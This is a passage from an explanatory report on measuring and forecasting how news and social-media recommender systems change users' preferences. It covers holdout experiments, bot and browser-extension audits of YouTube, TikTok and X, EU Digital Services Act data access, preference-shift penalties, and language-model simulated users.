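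For a news feed, the risk to the holdout population seems small, since many people use chronological feeds by choice. The researchers who studied X relied on this, and each participant gave informed consent and used a setting that was already open to every user. If people suspect that a recommender is harmful, the ethical worry applies at least as much to the people who get it as to the holdout population. A holdout also becomes harder to justify once the comparison shows that one feed is worse for people, because the company then has a reason to stop giving them that feed.

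Asking for consent can affect the measurement, because people who know which group they are in may answer differently because of it. Facebook's users did not know whether they were in the group without ads, which protected the survey but also gave them no choice about being in it. A company could reduce this tension by telling all new users that it runs comparisons and letting them opt out before it assigns anyone. It could also limit how long each person stays in the holdout population, but it would then have to replace them with new users, since anyone it moved over from the recommender would be a withdrawal case.

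### Average effects and individual readers

A holdout cannot identify which readers' preferences the recommender changed. On the probe menu, 30% of recommender users and 25% of holdout readers chose politics. The recommender may have led 5% of readers to choose politics and turned nobody away from it. Or it may have led all 30% to choose politics and turned away another 25% who would have chosen it under the chronological feed. Both patterns, and everything in between, produce the same two percentages.

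Of the recommender users who chose politics, anywhere from one in six to all of them could have done so because of the recommender. Larger samples would give a more precise estimate of the percentage who chose politics in each group, but would not narrow this range. A reader who complains that the app made her obsessed with politics may be right, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

Comparing subgroups helps a little. Gauthier and colleagues found signs that the effect on X came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but they considered the sample too small to test such differences reliably. With enough people, a company can estimate the average effect for readers of a certain age who began with a certain interest in politics. Even so, two readers who match on every recorded characteristic may have responded differently.

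Marketers use the same kind of data to find people they can influence. *Augmenting Limited and Biased RCTs through Pseudo-Sample Matching-Based Observational Data Fusion Method* (2025) describes uplift modelling, which predicts how much an action such as an advertisement will change each person's behaviour. The models are typically trained on data from randomised experiments. A news app could use its holdout to learn which readers are easiest to draw towards politics, and then either protect those readers or target them.

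### Monitoring, correcting and training

Companies can use a holdout population to monitor a system, correct their estimates, or provide training data. Monitoring is the simplest use, since the company only has to repeat the probe every few months and check whether the gap between the groups grows. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, many platforms already keep holdouts that receive none of their product changes, to measure the combined effect of those changes. Such a holdout would detect the combined effect of the news app's ten updates, each of which moved readers by one point.

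Correction means using the measured gap to adjust a number the company would otherwise use as it is. If recommender users choose politics 30% of the time and the induced change is 5 points, they would have chosen it an estimated 25% of the time on the chronological feed. Similarly, Hohnhold and colleagues used Google's long-term experiments to build models that predict how users' willingness to click will change, and included these predictions in the measures Google uses to judge changes to its ads. Partly as a result, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Because the gap is an average, it can correct a company's targets, but subtracting it from an individual reader's profile could make the profile less accurate.

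A company that measures its system's influence on users may not try to reduce it. Huszár and colleagues report that Twitter used the differences between its holdout population and other users to improve its personalised ranking. This complicated the experiment, because the algorithm kept changing in response to the results.

The most far-reaching option would be to train the system only on the holdout population, so that it learns only from people it has not influenced. The proposal comes from medicine, where *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes how acting on a good risk score can bias the data used to update it. If doctors treat patients with high scores, fewer of those patients fall ill. A new score trained on the results will underestimate their risk, and doctors who rely on it may stop treating people who need treatment. The paper suggests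 withholding the score for some patients and training the new score on their outcomes instead.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) works out how large such a group should be. The new score will be inaccurate for everyone if the group is too small, and too many patients will go without a score if it is too large. The paper proves that with a well-chosen size, the total cost can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. A population ten times as large then has only about 4.6 times the total cost, so the cost per patient falls. By contrast, the cost of using a score with a lasting bias grows in proportion to N. The paper therefore argues that it is often unethical not to have a holdout. It demonstrates the method on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but does not report using it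 in a clinic.

There seems to be no published example of a deployed recommender or chatbot that learns only from people it has never influenced. The nearest cases randomise what people see, not which people see the system:

- Pinterest shows unranked random results on a small share of requests and trains its ranking model on the responses. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that the resulting models performed better than those trained on ordinary logs. To avoid annoying anyone too much, each user gets random results only occasionally.
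- The food delivery company iFood randomises 0.5% of the recommendations it displays, according to *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood* (2025).
- KuaiRand, a public dataset of video recommendations, contains random videos inserted into ordinary recommendation lists. *When Category Means Move* (2026) selected 12,477 users who had received ordinary recommendations, and all but five of them had received random videos too.
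- The payments company Stripe adds randomness to its fraud detection so that it can train new models on unbiased data, as Manapat describes in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*.

Showing random results on Pinterest corrects for the fact that people can respond only to what they see. But these people have used the ordinary recommender the rest of the time, and if it has changed their tastes, the random data will reflect those changes. Only people who have never used the system can provide data free of its influence.

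Even a model trained on holdout readers would not fully solve the problem for a personalised system. The model learns how a person's reading history predicts what they will choose next, so when the news app applies it to a recommender user, it has to use a history that the recommender helped to shape. The company could instead use only what it knew about each reader before they first saw the recommender, such as their choices from an initial probe menu, to predict what similar readers come to prefer on a chronological feed. But these predictions would miss most of the differences between individual readers, and they would get worse as the initial choices aged.

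## Auditing a recommender from outside

A company can keep randomly chosen people away from its recommender, but a university team, a regulator or a newspaper normally cannot. Outsiders also have less data than they used to. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, describes how Twitter, now X, withdrew free research access to its data in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year. Auditors can still run accounts of their own, ask volunteers to share their feeds, or alter volunteers' feeds with software in the browser. These methods test different links in the feedback loop:

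| Link | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| System to exposure | What does the system show to someone with a given history? | Running bots, or comparing two feeds for the same user |
| Exposure to behaviour | How does what people see affect what they click, watch or share? | Altering real users' feeds and recording what they do |
| Exposure to preference | How does what people see affect what they are disposed to choose? | Altering real users' feeds and measuring their preferences separately |

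An auditor who records only a system's recommendations may learn little about what people read. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) used six months of internal logs from a mobile news app. Only 11.29% of clicks went to articles on the recommendation list that the app had logged for that reader that day, compared with 9.13% expected by chance. Readers also found articles through headlines, category tabs, search and notifications.

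### Bots that copy real viewers

Some early audits of YouTube used bots that clicked on one recommendation after another, and recorded where they ended up. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that this cannot show what the recommender caused. Even if the bot ends up with partisan videos, a person who ignored the recommendations might have watched videos that were just as partisan. Their method adds the missing comparison:

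1. The researchers took the browsing records of 87,988 people in a US panel of desktop users, covering October 2021 to December 2022. They found 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, and drew sequences of 120 consecutive videos from their histories. Each video got a partisanship score based on its channel.
2. They selected 125 sequences, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from viewers whose news was mostly far-right. Far-right sequences made up only 1.12% of the total, so a random sample would have contained too few.
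3. Four bots, each logged in to a Google account, played the first 60 videos of the same sequence. YouTube therefore had the same evidence about all four.
4. For the next 60 videos, one bot (the control) kept playing what the real person had watched. The other three followed only recommendations. One always played the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar's top 30, and another picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
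5. The researchers compared the average partisanship of the last 60 videos. They interpreted the control's score minus a recommendation-following bot's score as the part of the person's viewing that came from their own preferences.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations played less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a regression, the baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. Each far-right video in the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003 to the gap. The gap did not change as the bots moved through the 60 videos, so there was no sign that recommendations became steadily more extreme. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar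 results.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly recommendations adapt when someone's viewing changes. Bots played 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those a centrist viewer would get. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the sidebar adapted just as fast and the homepage more slowly.

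Someone who loses interest in far-right videos should therefore stop seeing them in the sidebar fairly soon. But the bots were programmed to switch. A real person would have to pass over the far-right videos still in the sidebar during those first 30 choices, and some might click on them and start the cycle again.

The main limitation is that a bot has no preferences to change. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, the experiment tests how the items shown (a) depend on earlier clicks (c), but a bot has no equivalent of a user's interests (μ). Suppose a man had no interest in far-right politics in 2018, developed one through two years of YouTube recommendations, and by 2022 was searching for far-right channels by name. The control bot would replay the videos he found by searching, the other bots would get milder recommendations, and researchers would attribute the difference to his preferences.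 That would correctly describe 2022 but would not show where his preferences came from.

Some of the videos that the real people watched were probably recommendations they had clicked on, so the control's path also reflects the recommender's influence. The comparison is between using YouTube as these people did and following only its recommendations, and neither side represents YouTube without a recommender.

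Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that popular accounts of manipulation by algorithms are overstated. Their experiment is good evidence against one such account, that YouTube offers partisan viewers videos that grow more extreme than those they would choose themselves. It is much weaker evidence about whether recommendations helped make them partisan. The results also apply only to desktop viewing after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

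### Drift in a TikTok feed

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used bots that reacted to what they were shown. The bots ran 68 accounts from US internet addresses in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account had an assigned interest in flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics, usually on one side of the debate. To establish the interest, the bot searched for videos on its topic and played 25 of them. After waiting a day, it scrolled through TikTok's For You feed for up to an hour a day, usually for 15 days.

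A language model, GPT-4.1, read each video's description and a transcript of its audio. If the video matched the account's interest and stance, the bot watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise the bot skipped it after a second or two. In most accounts, the bot also watched any cooking videos that appeared, because cooking was a neutral topic for comparison.

"Drift" in this audit means a gradual change in the mix of videos in the feed. Pecher and colleagues measured how the feed's mix changed in three respects: between videos that matched the account's interests and unrelated ones, between the polarising topic and cooking, and between the two sides of the debate. The topics differed enormously. Among accounts that had started with only a polarising topic, eight for each topic, the feeds contained the following over 15 days:

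| Topic | Videos on the topic, all eight accounts | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | Cooking took over |
| Flat earth | 735 | Topic grew at first, then cooking took over after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed at roughly 60–80% of videos, apart from brief dips |

When accounts had started with both cooking and a polarising topic, cooking dominated the feed in every case, even after the researchers played another 25 videos on the polarising topic.

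Political accounts mostly got videos from their own side, and the audit found no significant difference in how TikTok treated left and right. Four other accounts watched videos from both sides equally. On a scale from −1 (all videos opposed to right-wing politics) to 1 (all in favour), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. Earlier audits had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning content. Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events during the audit may partly explain their result. Four accounts over nine days also provide too little data to settle the question.

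Exposure audits can help rule out influence. If eight accounts interested in climate see only six climate videos in total over 15 days, the feed is unlikely to be changing people's views on climate through repetition. For US politics, the audit found that a user who likes political videos can get a feed dominated by them. Because the audit used bots, it can't show whether such a feed changes what the user wants.

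The shift towards cooking was partly a response to the bots, most of which watched every cooking video in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Pecher and colleagues doubt that the popularity of cooking explains the whole shift, since vaccination hashtags are about as popular as political ones but the feeds treated the two topics very differently. The study used the same language model to select what the bots watched and to label the videos for the results, so a misclassified video could affect both the feed and the measurement. On a test set, the model identified topics correctly at least 95% of the time and stances at least 90%.

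### One user, two feeds

The missing counterfactual is much less of a problem for exposure than for preferences, because an auditor can collect two feeds for the same user at the same moment. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) did this with 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the posts at the top of each person's algorithmic feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers built the chronological feed by fetching the latest posts from the accounts the person followed.

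Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used the same data to study which accounts gained or lost visibility. Most of the participants leaned left, so the researchers matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. They then counted how many of these 376 people had each account in their feeds:

| Account | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
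|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 94 | 179 |
| US president | 74 | 68 |
| *The New York Times* | 56 | 23 |
| Associated Press | 52 | 12 |
| Jack Posobiec (right-leaning) | 31 | 63 |

Right-leaning accounts gained visibility and left-leaning ones lost it, whether the feed belonged to a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. This agrees with the Twitter holdout's finding about politicians. But the chronological feeds were more divided along party lines than the algorithmic ones. Participants with the same politics were more likely to see the same accounts in them, presumably because people mostly follow accounts they agree with.

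To investigate why some accounts gained visibility, Efstratiou and colleagues ran a regression on 2,667 accounts. Accounts gained more if they posted more agitating content or if Musk, who owned the platform, had replied to or reposted them. Once the regression adjusted for these and other characteristics, a right-wing leaning had no detectable effect, although left-leaning accounts still lost visibility. This explanation is less certain than the counts in the table, because a language model labelled which posts were agitating and the accounts Musk interacted with may have differed in ways the regression missed. Efstratiou and colleagues say their work describes users' experience and is not a strict causal assessment.

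The comparison also misses some of the algorithm's past influence because, as Milli and colleagues note, people tend to follow accounts they come across in the algorithmic feed.

### Posts that people engage with but do not want

Milli and colleagues also mixed the top ten posts from each feed in random order and asked participants, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. Overall, participants rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they rated the algorithm's choices lower, by 0.18 standard deviations.

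The algorithm selected posts by predicted engagement, and Twitter had found in internal experiments that people spent more time on the platform with it than without it. Their behaviour suggested that they preferred the algorithmic feed, but when asked about political posts, they preferred the ones in the chronological feed. A company that used engagement to measure interest in politics would probably overestimate how much people wanted the political posts the algorithm selected.

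The political posts that the algorithm chose were angrier and more hostile towards the other side. After reading them, participants reported feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents. These reactions to individual posts may have faded within minutes. The study observed each feed at a single moment, so it could not detect whether months of such posts had changed what people wanted. Some participants may also have been unwilling to admit that they enjoy angry posts.

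In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third feed from the ten posts that each participant rated highest, out of about twenty. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithmic feed, mostly because it left out posts from the participant's political opponents and posts attacking the participant's own side. Hostility towards opponents was about the same in both feeds. Following people's stated preferences could therefore narrow what they see, although the researchers had few civil posts from opponents to choose from in such a small pool.

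### Changing the feed in the browser

To test whether exposure changes people, an auditor has to change what real people see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this without X's cooperation in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as dislike of the other party or support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four signs. The server then reordered the feed and returned it, with a delay of about three seconds.

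The researchers recruited US Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed one of two parallel experiments. For the first three days, the researchers left everyone's feed unchanged. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen treatment group in one experiment, and added hostile posts for a treatment group in the other. A control group in each experiment kept X's ordinary feed. The day after the experiment ended, everyone rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

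| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, compared with control | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

This is direct evidence that exposure affects attitudes. Attempts to please the researchers are unlikely to explain the result, because 74.2% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of rising hostility between US parties. But both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller.

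The experiment also helps separate a change in attitude from a passing mood. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. In the survey after the experiment, neither difference in anger was significant, but the difference in warmth was. The change in warmth therefore lasted at least until the next day, but nobody measured whether it lasted a week or a month.

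The researchers found no significant change in time spent on X or in how often people reposted or liked what they saw. An analyst with only the usage logs would probably have concluded that the change in the feed had not affected people. This is the reverse of the problem on the news app, where clicks changed more than preferences did.

Warmth towards a party's supporters is closer to a preference than a click is, but it is not a choice among options. The experiment used X's ordinary feed as the comparison, so it estimates the effect of hostile posts, not the effect of X's algorithm compared with a chronological feed.

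Auditors could adapt the method to measure induced change. On the news app, for example, they could recruit 2,500 readers, use a browser extension to put half of them on a chronological feed, and give everyone the same probe menu after six months. That would be enough to detect a 5-point effect if nobody dropped out. The auditors would need to recruit people as they joined the app to avoid running a withdrawal experiment. An extension cannot change what people see in a phone app, so participants would have to read in a browser, as Piccardi and colleagues asked theirs to do.

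### What EU law gives auditors

In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some access that companies would not otherwise have to provide. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU's population visit each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, added ChatGPT to the list of services they cover. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a conference talk that ChatGPT is listed as a search engine because the Act has no separate category for very large AI platforms.

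Companies on the list must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including their algorithms, and undergo independent audits. The risks include illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. None of the duties Peers lists requires a company to measure whether its system changes people's preferences. A feed that shifted people's political preferences might count as a risk to elections, but a company can assess that risk without running a holdout or a probe menu.

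Independent auditors sometimes contradict the companies they audit. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that Pornhub's auditor rejected its reasons for refusing site-wide age verification and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Google's latest assessment added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But Scott and Jahangir caution that these documents do not address whether the companies are keeping users safe. The auditor checks a company against its legal duties, and can find it fully compliant without estimating how its system affects people.

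Enforcement has also concentrated on exposure. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* announced a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes", in which TikTok shows people more and more of whatever they interact with. The Commission is concerned that repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage users' mental health. It can establish this without showing that the feed changed what anyone wants to watch. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts this as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok and notes that the company has faced no far-reaching consequences so far.

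The Act also requires these companies to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Auditors can use this feed as a baseline policy without the company's permission, but they need to assign volunteers to it at random, as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's existing settings.

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes to data for researchers. One, under Article 40(12), lets them apply directly to a company for data that is already public, such as posts. Pecher and colleagues also use this article as legal justification for running bots, which TikTok's terms of service forbid. Public posts do not show who saw them, so researchers cannot connect exposure to preferences through this route alone.

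Article 40(4) goes further and lets researchers vetted by a regulator request non-public data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) gives examples of such data, including individual histories of exposure and engagement, and the results of A/B tests. Researchers could use exposure histories to attempt the adjustments that usage logs allow. They could estimate the system's effect much more directly from the results of a long-running holdout like Twitter's, and measure preferences with a separate survey.

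Research under Article 40 has to concern systemic risks in the EU, so a study of how a music app changes people's tastes might not qualify. Companies can also object to a request, and Tech Policy Press points out that researchers and regulators have little opportunity to verify the objection. The most basic limit is that Article 40 covers only data that companies already hold, so a company that has never run a holdout or measured its users' preferences has no such results to share.

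## Forecasting a system's influence before release

A holdout population can reveal a recommender's effects on people only after those effects have occurred. If the news app's recommender leaves readers unable to stop scrolling, the company finds out six months later, when nearly every reader has already used it. Releasing it to 1% of readers first would reduce the number of people harmed, but not how badly each of them is harmed. The experiment on X also suggests that switching a feed off may not reverse its effects.

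A small release can also mislead the company. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that users and creators adapt to the policy that most of the platform runs. When a company tests a new policy on a small share of traffic, they are still adapted to the old one, which often makes the old policy look better than it would after a full launch of the new one. A company with twenty candidate policies would like to rule out the worst before trying them on anyone.

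### From past choices to future preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose using logs from earlier policies to forecast the preference change a new policy would induce. In their model, a person's preferences at step t are a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item is a list of the same length, x. An item's value to the person is uₜ · x, which is high when the two lists point in the same direction. Preferences are part of a larger internal state that also includes, for example, expectations about the feed. Each new state depends on the previous state and the slate of items the person has just seen.

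The log contains only slates and choices, so the researchers train a neural network to infer the preferences:

1. The network receives a person's slates and choices up to step t.
2. It outputs a probability for each set of preferences the person might have at step t + 1.
3. An assumed choice model, such as the logit rule, combines these preferences with the next slate to give each item a probability of being chosen.
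4. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the item the person actually chose.

In symbols, with h for the history so far and s for the next slate,

P(x | h, s) = Σᵤ P(x | u, s) · P(u | h)

The first factor on the right is the choice model, and the second is the network's estimate. Because the choice model already accounts for the slate, a change in the slate should not appear in the network's estimate as a change in preference.

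To forecast the effect of a new policy, developers start with a reader's real history and use the policy to generate the next slate. They draw a simulated choice from the predicted probabilities, add the slate and the choice to the history, and repeat. Averaging many of these runs, called roll-outs, gives a forecast of the reader's preferences at each future step.

Past recommendations have already influenced existing readers. Carroll and colleagues therefore train one more network to infer a person's preferences at the first recorded step from their later behaviour, and another to simulate what would have followed under a different policy. Together, these networks estimate how the same person's preferences would have changed on a random feed. In the study's simulation, these estimates were somewhat less accurate than estimates of future preferences.

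### Safe shifts and the penalty

A forecast does not show whether a change is unwanted. Carroll and colleagues list "safe shifts", paths of preference change that designers trust enough not to flag, instead of defining bad changes. Their two baselines are the person's initial preferences and the preferences the person would develop on a random feed.

They measure how far a policy takes someone from a safe path as

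D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the person chooses under the policy, uₜ is their preferences under the policy, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences they would have had on the safe path. E is the average over random outcomes. D is therefore how much more the person values the items they choose under the policy than they would value the same items with their safe-path preferences.

The penalised objective subtracts these distances from engagement. Let R be the total value of the chosen items under the person's current preferences, R₀ their value under the initial preferences, and R_rnd their value under the random-feed preferences. With penalty weights ν₁ and ν₂, the objective is

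R − ν₁(R − R₀) − ν₂(R − R_rnd)

If both weights are one-third, this equals (R + R₀ + R_rnd) / 3. The researchers gave the three terms equal weight, so their penalty amounts to judging every item from three points of view. For example, suppose a reader of the news app has come to like politics through the feed:

| | Value now | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Average |
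|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political article | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gardening article | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A policy trained on engagement alone prefers the reader to choose the political article, while a penalised policy prefers the gardening one.

Unlike an ordinary distance, D can be negative, which happens when people would have valued their choices more on the safe path. D covers only the items people choose, so it can leave out an interest that a feed has eliminated. If the reader stops caring about gardening while the feed serves her political articles that she values exactly as much as before, D is zero.

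### What the simulation found

Nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Preferences and items are points on a circle, and users value an item more the closer it is to their preference. All the users start near 130° and drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Their choices are more predictable around 80° and most predictable around 270°, where a recommender can get the most engagement.

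The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, using 7,500 to train the forecasting networks and 2,500 to check them. They then tested the penalty separately from the forecast, by training and scoring policies on the simulated users themselves, whose true preferences they knew. They compared reinforcement learning with a short-sighted policy that considers only the next step. These are the average scores over 1,000 trajectories, with sums as published:

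| Policy | Engagement (R) | Initial preferences (R₀) | Random-feed preferences (R_rnd) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning got the most engagement by moving users to the part of the circle where they were easiest to satisfy. What they ended up consuming had no value by the standards of their initial preferences. The short-sighted policy pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

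The penalty reduced the reinforcement learning policy's engagement by 2.21 points, or 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree, especially as the penalised policy also earned less engagement than the short-sighted one. But the penalty raised the value of what users consumed by 6.29 points under their initial preferences and by 5.66 under their random-feed preferences.

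The score of 16.05 sums the same three terms that the penalised policy was trained to maximise, so it is not independent evidence that users were better off. We would expect that policy to outscore one trained on engagement alone. The result does show that the penalty can change a policy's behaviour, and how much it reduces engagement. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether people's initial and random-feed preferences are a good standard for judging what they consume now. The penalised policy's users valued their choices at 5.28, but would have valued them at 6.21 under their initial preferences.

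The experiment also cannot show how often real recommenders manipulate preferences, because the researchers designed a setting in which manipulation is rewarded. There is little evidence from deployed systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a video recommender trained with reinforcement learning, in which one technical change raised watch time by 0.85%. The study that reported this figure did not separately test whether planning for users' future states contributed to the recommender's gains.

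### How accurate the forecasts were

A company cannot see its users' true preferences, so it would have to score policies with the forecasting networks. Carroll and colleagues compared forecast sums with true sums for four reinforcement learning policies. They had trained two on the simulated users and the other two on the forecasting model, as a company would to avoid experimenting on people.

| Policy | True sum | Forecast sum |
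|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained on the model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The forecasts ranked the penalised policy higher in both pairs. Training on the model also worked almost as well as training on users, with a true sum of 15.52 against 16.05. But the forecasts overestimated both unpenalised policies, which is the more dangerous error for a safety check. A company that approved every policy with a forecast above 7 would have released one with a true score of 3.36. If real forecasts err in the same way, a good forecast is a weaker reason to approve a policy than a bad forecast is to reject one.

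Even this accuracy came from unusually helpful data. In half the trajectories, the simulated feed picked at random from a set of slates that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed the same even mix as the random feed 80% of the time. Neither feed used the user's past behavior, so the data had none of the confounding that makes real logs hard to interpret. The data also included many examples close to the random-feed baseline. A network trained on a real news app's logs would have to extrapolate how readers with little interest in politics would respond to months of political articles.

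The choice model is another weak point. The estimates held up when it was somewhat wrong but got worse with larger errors, and the researchers tested only errors in how reliably users chose in different parts of the circle. Different preferences can also lead to the same choices, so a network may predict clicks well and still be wrong about what people want.

The simulated users always chose something from the slate and never left, but real people can resist a feed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who click less whenever their opinions stray too far from where they began. If the recommended content and their friends' opinions are both far enough from that starting point, their probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. The model assumes this behaviour, but if some real users do act this way, the logs of a mild feed would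 contain no examples of it. A network trained on those logs would wrongly predict that these users would keep clicking on a more aggressive feed.

Even with better forecasts, the penalty would still fall on welcome change. If a music app gives a listener a taste for jazz, the penalty is the same whether the listener is delighted or regrets it. A harmful habit adds nothing to the random-feed penalty if it would also have developed on a random feed. Designers could add other safe shifts to the list, but they would need to know which changes people welcome. Another approach is to remove the system's incentive to change people, which does not require designers to set a penalty for each shift.

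### Learning from real data

Lankireddy and colleagues divide research on changing preferences into work that assumes a rule for how people change and work that learns the rule from data. Their own work belongs to the first group. They assume that recommendations pull users' preferences towards the recommended items, and find that algorithms that experiment less can polarise users. They place the method of Carroll and colleagues in the second group. Many commercial-style recommenders also learn from data how tastes change, but Lankireddy and colleagues note that these systems are designed to make better recommendations, and that their effect on preferences remains unclear.

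*A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) uses real film data to estimate how strongly people prefer a genre, given how often they have chosen it. It estimates a strong preference for comedy, with little uncertainty, for users whose past choices were about 83% comedy, and a weaker, less certain preference for those at about 49%. The paper leaves preferences that change with trends or outside influences for future work, so its framework is not yet enough to forecast the preference change a system would cause.

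Learning from real logs also risks mistaking changes in the system for changes in people. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* examines what happens after a temporary campaign promotes one kind of content. In its model, the effect persists only if the recommender learns from people's responses during the campaign and then keeps showing them more of that content. A forecaster who looked only at clicks might conclude that the campaign had permanently changed people's tastes. The method of Carroll and colleagues can avoid this error if the company has logged everything it displayed, because the network also receives the slates.

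### Language models as simulated users

Some researchers use a large language model to simulate each user. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) gives a language model a real person's viewing history and has it write five possible personas, each with an age, an occupation and a personality. It keeps the persona that best distinguishes the person's own history from other people's. The simulated user then browses pages of recommendations, chooses what to watch, rates it, and stores the experience in a memory that influences later choices.

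A simulated user could in principle respond to a feed that no real person has seen, then answer a probe menu after six simulated months. It is hard to know whether real people would change in the same way, and most checks so far have tested something easier.

One check is whether simulated users' choices match the tastes of the people they represent. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) describes ContextSim, which gives each simulated user a daily schedule with moods, errands and a budget. When half of the films on a list came from the person's real history, ContextSim classified 82% of the list correctly. When only one in ten did, its accuracy was 71%, although rejecting every film would have scored 90%. The researchers also had the simulated users rated on how human they seemed, but they used another language model as the judge.

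Predicting exactly what someone will do next is harder. In tests reported in *AlignUSER* (2026), several earlier simulators and general-purpose language models matched a person's next action only about 8% to 23% of the time.

A simulator can forecast average effects without predicting every action correctly, so comparisons with past A/B tests are more relevant. *SimGym* (2026) reports that simulated shoppers modelled on a merchant's real customers can reliably predict the results of tests on online storefronts. Bougie and colleagues compared ContextSim with 55 past tests on a food recommendation platform, and its estimates of how many pages people visited tracked the real results better than those of rival simulators. They also used it to choose settings for a live recommender. The average viewing ratio in the real logs was 0.589 with these settings and 0.521 with the original ones. These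 results are good evidence that simulated users can help a company raise engagement, but not that they can predict changes in preference. A company could also use the same tool to find policies that hold people's attention by changing their preferences.

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, got less encouraging results from 67 past marketing tests at a large online retailer. For each test, they simulated 1,000 real customers and showed each one both versions. The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of tests, while always guessing that the new version would do better would have been right in 57%. Because the original tests were noisy, repeating them would have produced the same direction only about 69% of the time. The predicted effects were also far too large. On 16 of the tests, the researchers corrected much of this by comparing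 simulated with real behaviour from before each test began, which reduced the squared error about 77-fold. A company could correct forecasts of preference change in a similar way only if it had measured real preferences.

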